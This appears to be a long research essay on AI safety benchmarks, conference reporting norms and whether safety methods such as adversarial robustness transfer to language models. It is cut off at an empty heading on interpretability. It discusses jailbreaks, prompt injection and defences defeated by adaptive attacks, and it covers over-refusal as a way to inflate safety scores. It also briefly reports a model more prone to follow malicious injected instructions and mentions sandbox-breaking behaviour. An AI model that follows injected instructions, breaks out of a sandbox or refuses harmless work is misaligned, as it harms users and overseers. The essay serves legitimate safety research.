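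Research projects often have several kinds of funder. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation, Coefficient Giving, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, among others. Nobody could say which of these funders was responsible for a project like that. Researchers may also call their work "safety" because funders like the word, so anyone measuring the growth of safety research has to check whether the research itself has changed.

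### How closely safety scores follow capability

If benchmarks direct a field's effort, as the advocates argue, it matters whether a safety benchmark measures safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether models get better safety scores simply by becoming more capable.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, which covered mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects. They rescaled the scores so that every test had the same average and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

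w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is the model's rescaled score on one test and each w is the weight of that test. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' scores, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models twice, by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

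ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

For comparison, two of the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capabilities therefore looks much like another capability test. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 0.4 low. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer.

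| Safety benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
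| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it examined mostly rose with models' general capabilities. One of these benchmarks was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had helped create. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise that something is wrong, which requires general knowledge, but not whether the model will refrain from doing it.

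A correlation of −0.88 is as strong as one of 0.88, so WMDP measures something closely related to capability. But more capable models usually score worse on it, so a company can't improve its score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues therefore consider such benchmarks hard to misuse for safetywashing. For dangerous abilities, a close connection with capability may also be what the tester wants to know about. The 53 specialists who rated research areas for *Expert Survey* placed tests of dangerous abilities, including hacking and deception, among the most promising. Cybench is one such test.

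The choice of formula sometimes determines a benchmark's result. Calibration, for example, is the match between confidence and accuracy. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who predicts a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. So is a forecaster who says 90% on some days and 10% on the others, if it rains on exactly 90% and 10% of those days, but the second forecaster's predictions are more useful. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, reflects this greater knowledge as well as calibration. It is 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second, where lower is better.

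Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated with it at 0.20. A developer that reported the Brier score could present a more knowledgeable model as a better calibrated one.

A high correlation across many models doesn't prove that every improvement on a benchmark is a capability gain. A researcher could take one model, make it more truthful without making it more knowledgeable, and measure the change with TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can solve the problem, but they doubt that people will keep doing this once a benchmark is popular. They cite research on image recognition, where people proposed scores that controlled for general ability, but later researchers moved away from them.

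They also explain why this confusion persists. Companies like to report progress on safety, especially when the public or a regulator is watching. Researchers may describe capability work as safety work to win grants, and others tend to accept a paper as safety research if it comes from a famous safety team. Grants and prizes meant to attract people to safety can therefore also attract people who relabel their work as safety research without changing the research itself.

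### What the same label can hide

Desai and colleagues have since tested whether safety benchmarks agree with one another. If two benchmarks are meant to measure the same thing but rank models differently, at least one of them isn't measuring it well. The study covered 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of which concerned safety. They grouped benchmarks that claimed to measure similar things and checked whether these ranked the models in a similar order.

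Capability benchmarks in the same group mostly agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't, especially those for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content. Some of the rankings ran in opposite directions. Desai and colleagues warn that the disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate problems. Still, a company that uses only one bias benchmark can't claim to have measured bias in general.

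For example, in one question from BBQ, a popular test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across the 53 models, BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits an earlier finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on BBQ's unambiguous questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

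The format of a test also mattered, sometimes more than its subject. Benchmarks in which another language model grades written answers tended to produce similar rankings, even when they were described as measuring different things. A model might therefore score well partly because its writing style suits the grader.

Some benchmarks did work as intended. A model can score highly on a test of refusing harmful requests by refusing almost everything, so other researchers built "over-refusal" tests, which use harmless requests that an overly cautious model might reject. Desai and colleagues found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on over-refusal. Reporting both scores makes it harder to pass off excessive caution as safety.

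Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in R-Judge, which gives a model records of what AI agents did and asks whether each was safe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose a model always answers "unsafe". It catches every unsafe record, and if a fraction π of the records is unsafe, then π of its warnings are correct. Its F1 score is

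2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as guessing.

Wang and colleagues also compared R-Judge with two benchmarks that test what agents do, and the three ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it wrongly called 96% of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's main score depends on how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses, and a small model's good score may partly reflect incompetence.

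AgentHarm is still of some use. Its ranking agreed fairly well with a separate test of whether people could trick models into answering harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge. Because that test measures compliance with harmful requests, the agreement is some evidence that AgentHarm does too, but it is little evidence about other kinds of safety.

Comparisons like these also need plenty of models. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Ren and colleagues used 26 models, a sample better suited to identifying correlations near 0.8 than to deciding whether 0.33 differs from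 0.45.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature on 210 safety benchmarks as safety engineers might, using Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety. They recorded which risks each benchmark tests for, how it measures them and how it connects those measurements to real-world harm.

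Of the benchmarks reviewed, 170, or 81%, test only for known problems with prepared questions. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers already expect. Only two are designed in a way that might reveal an unforeseen kind of failure. This matters to people who worry about advanced AI because they expect new kinds of failure. Only about a third of the benchmarks come with a clear statement of which risks they leave out.

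The scores are also crude, because 79% of the benchmarks mainly report a pass or failure rate, which counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In 68% of the benchmarks the model answers a single message, although many people use chatbots in long conversations and companies increasingly let agents act on their own.

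Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to estimate how often a dangerous situation arises as well as how often the model fails in it. Suppose two companies each receive a million requests a day and use the same model, which gives a harmful answer to 1% of dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous at the first company and one in 100,000 at the second, the model gives about ten harmful answers a day at the first and about one every ten days at the second. Its benchmark score is the same in both cases, although the first company has a hundred times as many failures.

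They make ten recommendations and turn them into a checklist. Designers should state what their benchmark leaves out, look for unfamiliar failures, justify how they rank harms, report how uncertain the results are and record the exact versions of everything they used. Designers should also compare the benchmark's questions with real use and revise the benchmark as conditions change.

Yu and colleagues tried the checklist on AIR 2024, a benchmark based on eight sets of government rules and 16 company policies. They praised its broad coverage and its clear account of whose rules it follows. But AIR 2024 uses single messages, most of them written by a language model, and reports refusal rates without a margin of error. It also doesn't explain how a refusal rate translates into risk once people use the model. The trial shows that the checklist can find faults in a carefully made benchmark, but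 somebody would have to check records of real failures to learn whether fixing those faults leads to fewer accidents.

The checklist conflicts with the Center for AI Safety's advice to attract researchers with benchmarks that give one overall score and need no human judges. Yu and colleagues want several kinds of evidence, data from real use and help from the people a system might harm. They acknowledge that this is expensive and could widen the gap between rich and poor research groups. A benchmark that follows all their advice might measure safety much better but attract far fewer of the mainstream researchers the strategy is meant to reach.

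## Whether conference rules and model documentation change practice

A checklist like the one Yu and colleagues wrote only helps if researchers follow it. Since 2019, conference organisers, a university and outside monitors have tried to get people in machine learning to discuss harm, share their code and document their models. Five of these attempts are unusually well documented. They concern reporting more than safety, but they are the best evidence on how mainstream researchers respond when somebody tries to create a norm. They differ in whether a person who ignored the norm could lose a publication, a grant or a product release.

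### A compulsory statement about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submitted paper to include a broader impact statement covering its good and bad consequences for society. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate team of ethics experts. The forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement* quotes the rules, which also allowed the organisers to reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and people doing very theoretical work could write that it didn't apply.

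*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words and the median was 138, so a typical statement was one short paragraph. Some said only "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, but the share was 25% in theory and 2% in applications.

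Ashurst and colleagues also counted words to see whether authors focused on benefits. Synonyms for "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Only 37% of statements contained any synonym for "limitation". The method is crude, as they acknowledge, because an author who mentions healthcare probably means a benefit without using a positive word. The word "privacy" appeared 403 times across the collection and "safety" 202 times, or about once for every nine statements.

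*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), by Nanayakkara and colleagues, reports a closer reading of 300 statements. Of these, 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, and 19% privacy. Some authors left out harms altogether, and others discussed only the consequences for their own technical field.

In a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, the vast majority of authors said they had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. But 16% had asked somebody else for help, and some who supported the rule said the thinking was the most valuable part. So the requirement did get some authors to reflect when they might not have otherwise.

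Ashurst and colleagues attribute much of the weak response to incentives. Authors had to write a statement, but nobody had set a standard for it. The collection contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether a bad statement ever led to a rejection, but it does show that a paper with a two-word statement could be accepted.

The organisers dropped the separate statement after one year. Authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility, and NeurIPS (2021) replaced it with a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. Authors answered each question with yes, no or "n/a" and pointed to the part of the paper that supported the answer. One question was whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. The question made the subject harder to overlook, but responses were now more difficult to study because the discussion could be anywhere in the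 paper.

The NeurIPS checklist is still compulsory in 2026. Under the guidelines in *PaperInformation / PaperChecklist*, the organisers reject a paper without review if the checklist is missing. But NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers in its handbook that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should generally reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. Authors should consider negative effects but don't need a section on them. Volunteer ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but can't reject it, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

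This leniency makes sense because authors would learn to write "yes" if a "no" led to rejection. But it also means that the only binding requirement is to include the form.

### Sharing code

NeurIPS had tried a different norm a year before the impact statements. Machine learning experiments run on computers, so other people should be able to repeat them easily, but often they can't. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to reproduce the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that many papers leave out something essential.

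In its 2019 reproducibility programme, NeurIPS expected, but did not require, accepted papers with new algorithms to come with code by the final submission. It made all authors fill in a reproducibility checklist, with questions such as whether they had described how they ran their experiments. It also invited people to try to reproduce accepted papers, and teams from 73 institutions signed up to test 173 of them, often as a university course project.

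The share of accepted papers that came with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019, a large change for a rule with no penalty. Companies also took part, although many of their researchers released code only after their papers had been accepted.

The policy may not explain all of the increase. ICML, another large conference, reached 67% in the same year, which suggests that sharing code was becoming more common across the field. But ICML had also begun to encourage code, so its figure doesn't show what would have happened without a policy. A similar conference that didn't change its rules would be a better comparison. If the share there had risen from 50% to 65% while the share at NeurIPS rose from 50% to 75%, the policy could account for about 10 of the 25 points. Pineau and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the programme, had no such comparison. They wrote that they had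 no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

Reviewers reported that a paper had come with code in 5,298 cases. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases and found it useful in 1,315, about a quarter of the times it was available. Only 34% of reviewers said that the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Some of those answers were odd. Researchers said they had clearly defined their measures and statistics for 87% of papers, yet for 36% they said that error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, didn't apply.

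Conferences on language processing introduced their own checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) examined 10,405 responses to it and found that authors reported more details of their experiments after it was introduced, but promised to release code for only 46% of submissions. Reviewers rated those papers as more reproducible, so sharing code brought authors some benefit even without a rule.

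More recent figures suggest that the increase has stopped. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, reports that the share of published papers with code has stagnated at 40% to 50%, depending on the venue. These figures are a reason not to extrapolate the rise from 2018 to 2019, but they don't prove that NeurIPS has fallen back from 74.4%, because the two counts cover different conferences and may use different methods. NeurIPS still only encourages authors to submit code and doesn't require reviewers to read it, whereas VLDB, a database conference, requires code.

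As an experiment, NeurIPS (2026) has made the reproducibility challenge an official track of this year's conference. Researchers whose reproduction study has passed review at a partner journal can present it in the track, so that checking someone else's work can earn them some of the credit they would get for a new method.

### Making a grant wait

Stanford University tied its norm to funding through the Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) set up and describe in *ESR*. The review is meant to fill a gap left by universities' existing review boards for research on people. Those boards protect the people who take part in a study but don't consider how a finished AI system might affect everyone else, and most AI research at Stanford never goes before them.

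The review works through one of the university's own grant programmes. The programme first judges proposals on scientific merit and sends those it wants to fund to the ethics panel. The researchers explain the aim of their project, whom it might affect and how they plan to carry it out. The panel may then raise concerns and ask for changes. The programme can't release the money until the review is complete.

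This timing has two advantages over a statement in a finished paper. The researchers can still change the project, and they want something from the institution that is asking. Most funders also ask about impact, but *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements (2021)* says their criteria tend to stress public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms.

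In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and dual use, meaning that someone could use a beneficial technology to do harm. Of the researchers who gave feedback, 58% felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects to it.

These answers are encouraging, but they come from a small group at one wealthy university, and the people who created the review asked the questions. The 58% is also the share of researchers who reported an influence, not the share of proposals that changed. One researcher may call a new paragraph in the proposal an influence, while another may mean that the team dropped a dangerous experiment. An outsider could learn more by comparing each proposal before and after the review and checking two years later whether the team kept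 its promises.

### Labels for models

A model card is a short document that describes how a model works, what it is for and where it fails. It is based on nutrition labels and the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic parts. A hospital that downloads a model should be able to look up which patients the developers tested it on, just as an engineer can look up the voltage a capacitor tolerates.

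*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (42.8%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The norm had therefore reached most of what people used, even though the site did not require cards.

The cards themselves were often thin. A program searched each one for keywords to work out which sections the developer had filled in.

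| Section | All 32,111 cards | The 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed, the information a cautious user most needs. The share of model cards with a section on limitations was also falling. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a newer but much smaller study, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 cards it examined, but anything on interpretability in only about 20%. The two studies chose and read their cards differently, so the 90% figure doesn't show that developers have improved.

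About 85% of the environmental sections in model cards appeared to come from software that builds a model and writes part of its card automatically. Few developers had written about carbon emissions themselves; most had left in what the software included by default. Safety tests that a program can run and report without help could spread the same way. Defaults would work less well for a thoughtful account of how people might misuse a model.

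Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether better cards made models more popular. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the change in these models' downloads with the change for 92 similar models. In the first of two batches, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. In the second, they rose by 29%, with no clear change in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. They may be right, but one batch had only 26 models and the other 16, so luck could also explain much of the difference between batches.

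If good model cards attract users, developers have a selfish reason to write them. That reason is weaker for the limitations section, since a frank list of faults may put users off.

### Scoring the companies

A few large companies build the most capable models, and conferences and grant panels have little influence over them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities try to influence these companies by scoring them in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Foundation models are large models that other people build products on. The researchers give a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses, such as the sources of its training data, the energy it used and how outsiders can report a flaw.

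| Edition | Companies scored | How the team got its information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own search for six | 41 | 95 |

The first two editions look like a success, though part of the rise in scores came from a new method that let companies earn points by answering a questionnaire. After seeing the low scores of 2023, companies prepared reports for the second edition, and each published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Several gained points for clarifying that they didn't use human labour to create training data, which is useful to know but isn't a change in how they work.

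The average score then fell almost to where it had started. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a decline in transparency, but it also changed the questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also cautions that the criteria are new. The drop could reflect less disclosure, harder questions or the addition of more secretive companies.

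New entrants can't explain all of the decline. Six companies that the team had also scored in 2024 lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 29 for Meta and 37 for Mistral. Mistral had supplied a report in 2024 but not in 2025, so some of its fall may reflect less cooperation with the index. Meta did supply one and still fell from 60 to 31. The clearest evidence comes from individual facts, such as AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosing in 2024 how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model but no longer doing so in 2025, although it remained one of the top scorers.

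Wan and colleagues found that the three highest scores belonged to companies that sell mainly to other businesses, led by IBM with 95, perhaps because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one. Most companies publish safety test results, but they rarely give enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests, and none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. A model trained on the test questions may score well without being any safer.

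### What people could lose

The five attempts offered very different reasons to comply.

| Attempt | What happened | What people risked by not complying |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements, NeurIPS 2020 | 90% of accepted papers attempted one, mostly in a paragraph | Possible rejection of unethical research, but no standard for the statement itself |
| Code policy, NeurIPS 2019 | The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% to 74.4% | No formal penalty |
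| Ethics and Society Review | 58% of researchers who gave feedback reported an influence on their project | The grant, until they completed the review |
| Model cards on Hugging Face | 42.8% of models had one, usually without limitations | No penalty from the site |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell to 41 | A low public score |

These records contain no case of a researcher losing a publication or a grant for thinking too little about harm, or of a company having to hold back a model because it had documented it badly. The rules may still have influenced behavior, since nobody would be penalized if the threat of a penalty made everyone comply. At Stanford, grant money depended on the review, so a team that wanted its grant had good reason to complete it.

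NeurIPS can enforce a rule when it chooses to. In 2026, the chairs of its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used detection software to check whether authors had followed the policy on writing with AI. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its June newsletter that it would reject 178 submissions, or 18.4% of the track, without review, and would ask for evidence that people had done substantial work on another 123. No comparable check exists for the quality of a paper's discussion of harm. Such a check would be harder to build because reviewers would first have to agree on what a good discussion is.

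The code policy had no penalty and was followed by the largest measured change, while the compulsory impact statement often produced a few vague sentences, so penalties don't explain compliance very well. One likely reason is that nearly half of authors were already sharing code when NeurIPS began to expect it, and sharing it helped other people to use and cite their work. Few had written about the social consequences of theoretical work, and doing so didn't benefit them. This fits Hendrycks and Woodside's view that safety becomes a norm after many people are already doing the work. It also suggests that a conference rule can more easily speed up a habit that benefits researchers than create one that doesn't.

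Still, these five cases can't settle whether such rules and documentation change practice. They involved different requests, different groups and different measures of the result, and nobody assigned researchers or companies to the rules at random. Stanford's review may have worked well because funding depended on it, because it came early in a project, or because the people who apply for these grants at Stanford are unusually willing to talk about ethics.

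NeurIPS is well placed to test whether such rules change practice, because it already runs randomised experiments on its own review process. It could choose half of its submissions at random and tell their authors in advance that a reviewer will score the discussion of harm and that the score will count. Readers who didn't know which group a paper was in could then judge how specific its discussion was and whether the authors had changed anything in the research itself.

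## Whether safety tools outlast the systems they were built for

Sharing code is useful whatever kind of model a researcher builds, but a safety method may work only on the kind of model it was designed for. Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers tested most safety methods on image classifiers or programs that play simple games. The most capable systems of 2026 are language models, and many act as agents. If the earlier work is of little use on these systems, there is little reason to expect today's work to help with advanced AI, which may differ just as much from current models.

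Hendrycks and Woodside predicted in 2022 that datasets and people would survive such a change but most methods would not. Four lines of research are old enough to test this prediction: anomaly detection, robustness to inputs designed to cause errors, interpretability, and preference training. System cards give the best public evidence of what developers now use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is especially detailed. The two are the same model, but Fable, the version for general use, has stricter safeguards.

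### Anomaly detection

In 2016 Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a very simple anomaly detector, which uses a classifier's own confidence. A classifier gives every category a probability, and the detector scores an input x as

a(x) = 1 − max pₖ(x),

where pₖ(x) is the probability of category k. If a program for skin photographs gives one condition 97%, the score is 0.03. If its best guess gets only 35%, the score is 0.65, and a doctor should probably look at the photograph.

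Using a classifier's confidence to detect anomalies worked better than chance, but classifiers are often very confident about things they have never seen. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote in 2022 that progress on detecting anomalies in images had been even slower than progress on robustness. They thought that even a classifier with perfect accuracy on ordinary images would be far from solving the problem. The field was also fairly small. Its most cited paper had a little over 1,000 citations, while one paper on robustness had more than 10,000, and few people were working on detecting anomalies in text.

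Language models made anomalies harder to define. A skin classifier has a known set of training photographs, so anything very different from them is unfamiliar. A language model's training data covers much of the internet, and developers rarely publish it. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that the old boundary between training data and new data has largely disappeared. The paper is about privacy and attacks, but the same change undermines anomaly detection, as does the fact that a dangerous request can be ordinary text.

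The September 2026 card has no section on anomaly detection. Anthropic instead runs separate classifiers that detect specific kinds of misuse. When one flags a hacking request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This closely resembles the "conservative fallback" that Hendrycks and Woodside wanted anomaly detectors to trigger. It is also binding in a narrow sense, because the classifier's result changes how the request is handled without anyone having to decide. But the classifiers cover only the dangers Anthropic anticipated, and anomaly detection was meant to catch the rest. Anthropic also found that the older models behave slightly worse on several measures, though they are less able to help someone do harm.

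The fallback also isn't good evidence that research on anomaly detectors proved useful. Engineers used fail-safes long before deep learning, and Hendrycks and Mazeika took the idea from them. The published detection methods are still well known among researchers, but nothing in the card indicates that Anthropic uses them.

### Robustness on pictures

In 2013 researchers at Google and several universities reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture. This looked like an ideal problem for mainstream researchers because it was surprising and easy to define and score. Many settled on a standard version in which an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps out of 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures a classifier still gets right under the strongest attacks available.

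The most successful defence is adversarial training. For each training picture, the developer searches for the most damaging change the rules allow and trains the classifier on the altered picture. In symbols, the developer chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where x is the picture, y is its correct label and L measures the classifier's error. The condition on δ means that no pixel changes by more than 8 steps. Ordinary training is the same calculation with δ fixed at zero.

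Progress was slow. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, a team at MIT reached a robust accuracy of about 46% in 2017, and the record in 2024 was about 74%. Ordinary classifiers had already passed 95% on unaltered pictures by 2017. Thousands of papers had still not solved a version of the problem limited to small pictures and one kind of small change. Hendrycks and Woodside noted in 2022 that no model matched human robustness even on handwritten digits, and that closing the gap just by scaling up existing methods would be too expensive. Adversarial training also made image classifiers considerably less accurate on ordinary pictures.

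Robustness was clearly separate from capability. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that attackers could often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. Improving robustness was therefore unlikely to speed up AI development by accident, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety research to avoid doing that.

Many reported successes turned out to be false. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner retested ten methods for detecting altered pictures, and all ten failed. The next year, they and Anish Athalye retested nine defences that ICLR had accepted, of which six failed completely and one failed partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues defeated all thirteen defences they had chosen from leading conferences. Most of these defences had passed peer review, so a high score in a published paper was weak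 evidence that a defence would work, and an engineer who relied on those papers in 2018 would have been less safe than one who assumed that nothing worked.

After almost a decade of research on robustness, few companies used the tools it had produced. *Ares* (2022), which introduced software for simulating contests between attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial attacks but had no tools to study or prevent them. One respondent said the subject "looks futuristic".

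### Why language models made robustness harder

Rando and colleagues argue that the problem has since become harder to define, solve and evaluate. They are insiders in the field. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, and Carlini co-wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety".

When somebody attacks an image classifier, anyone can see whether it gave the wrong label. An attack on a chatbot succeeds if the answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Non-experts find it hard to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work. Chatbot attacks also have no natural equivalent of the limit of 8 steps on how much an attacker can change each pixel of an image, since an attacker can write anything. If the model's files are public, the attacker can also retrain the model.

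Computers can find damaging changes to an image better than people can, and developers can train image classifiers on those changes. Some defences for these classifiers come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. For text, Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know. Text attacks also have no comparable size limit, so it isn't clear what anyone could prove about a defence.

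Checking whether a defence works is also harder. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the defence uses a filter similar to that judge, it can get a nearly perfect score because both miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams that think they are testing the same system may be testing different versions.

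Machine unlearning, which tries to remove something from a trained model, shows that even an exact solution may not carry over to newer systems. Researchers had exact methods for making a classifier forget a particular training example, but developers of language models want to remove whole subjects, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, while keeping the rest of biology. The exact methods don't apply because nobody can identify the training examples that contain such a subject.

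Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. This reply has some merit, but the strategy depends on work on toy problems preparing researchers for real ones, and in this case that work mostly didn't produce defences that transferred.

Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average attack but see very little improvement against the worst ones. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of attempts, and each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. If the safeguard stops 99.99%, the chance falls to about 10%, which is a real improvement but still a high risk if one success is enough to cause a disaster.

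Defences also continued to fail. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities retested twelve recent defences for language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported almost no successful attacks.

Anthropic's recent test results have the same limitation as other results on known attacks. The company reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5 or better on every such test, but warned that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

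Robustness has nevertheless begun to affect decisions. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than earlier models, Anthropic set its classifiers to block more requests than necessary while it worked on making them more robust, knowing that this would stop some harmless work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers just as robust. This is the clearest case of a binding result among the four lines of work, because doubts about robustness limited what paying customers could do. Those limits also give companies a commercial reason to fund robustness research.

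Researchers who had studied attacks on images were ready to work on these newer problems. Zhang and Tramèr, for example, helped create AgentDojo, the prompt injection test that won a SafeBench prize. They brought the habit of distrusting a defence until somebody who understands it has tried hard to break it. Adversarial training is also still used, in the looser form of training on known attacks.

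This is still a poor result for a strategy that relies on the field's ability to solve well-defined problems. A clear definition, a standard score and plenty of researchers were not enough to solve robustness. Hendrycks and Woodside did call progress slow in 2022, and admitted that little knowledge seemed to pass between work on images and text. Rando and colleagues nonetheless want researchers seeking scientific understanding to return to narrow, formal problems, because they see little hope of solving vague problems if even the formal ones stay unsolved. That should produce more trustworthy papers, but the history of CIFAR-10 gives no reason to expect working defences soon.

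### Interpretability

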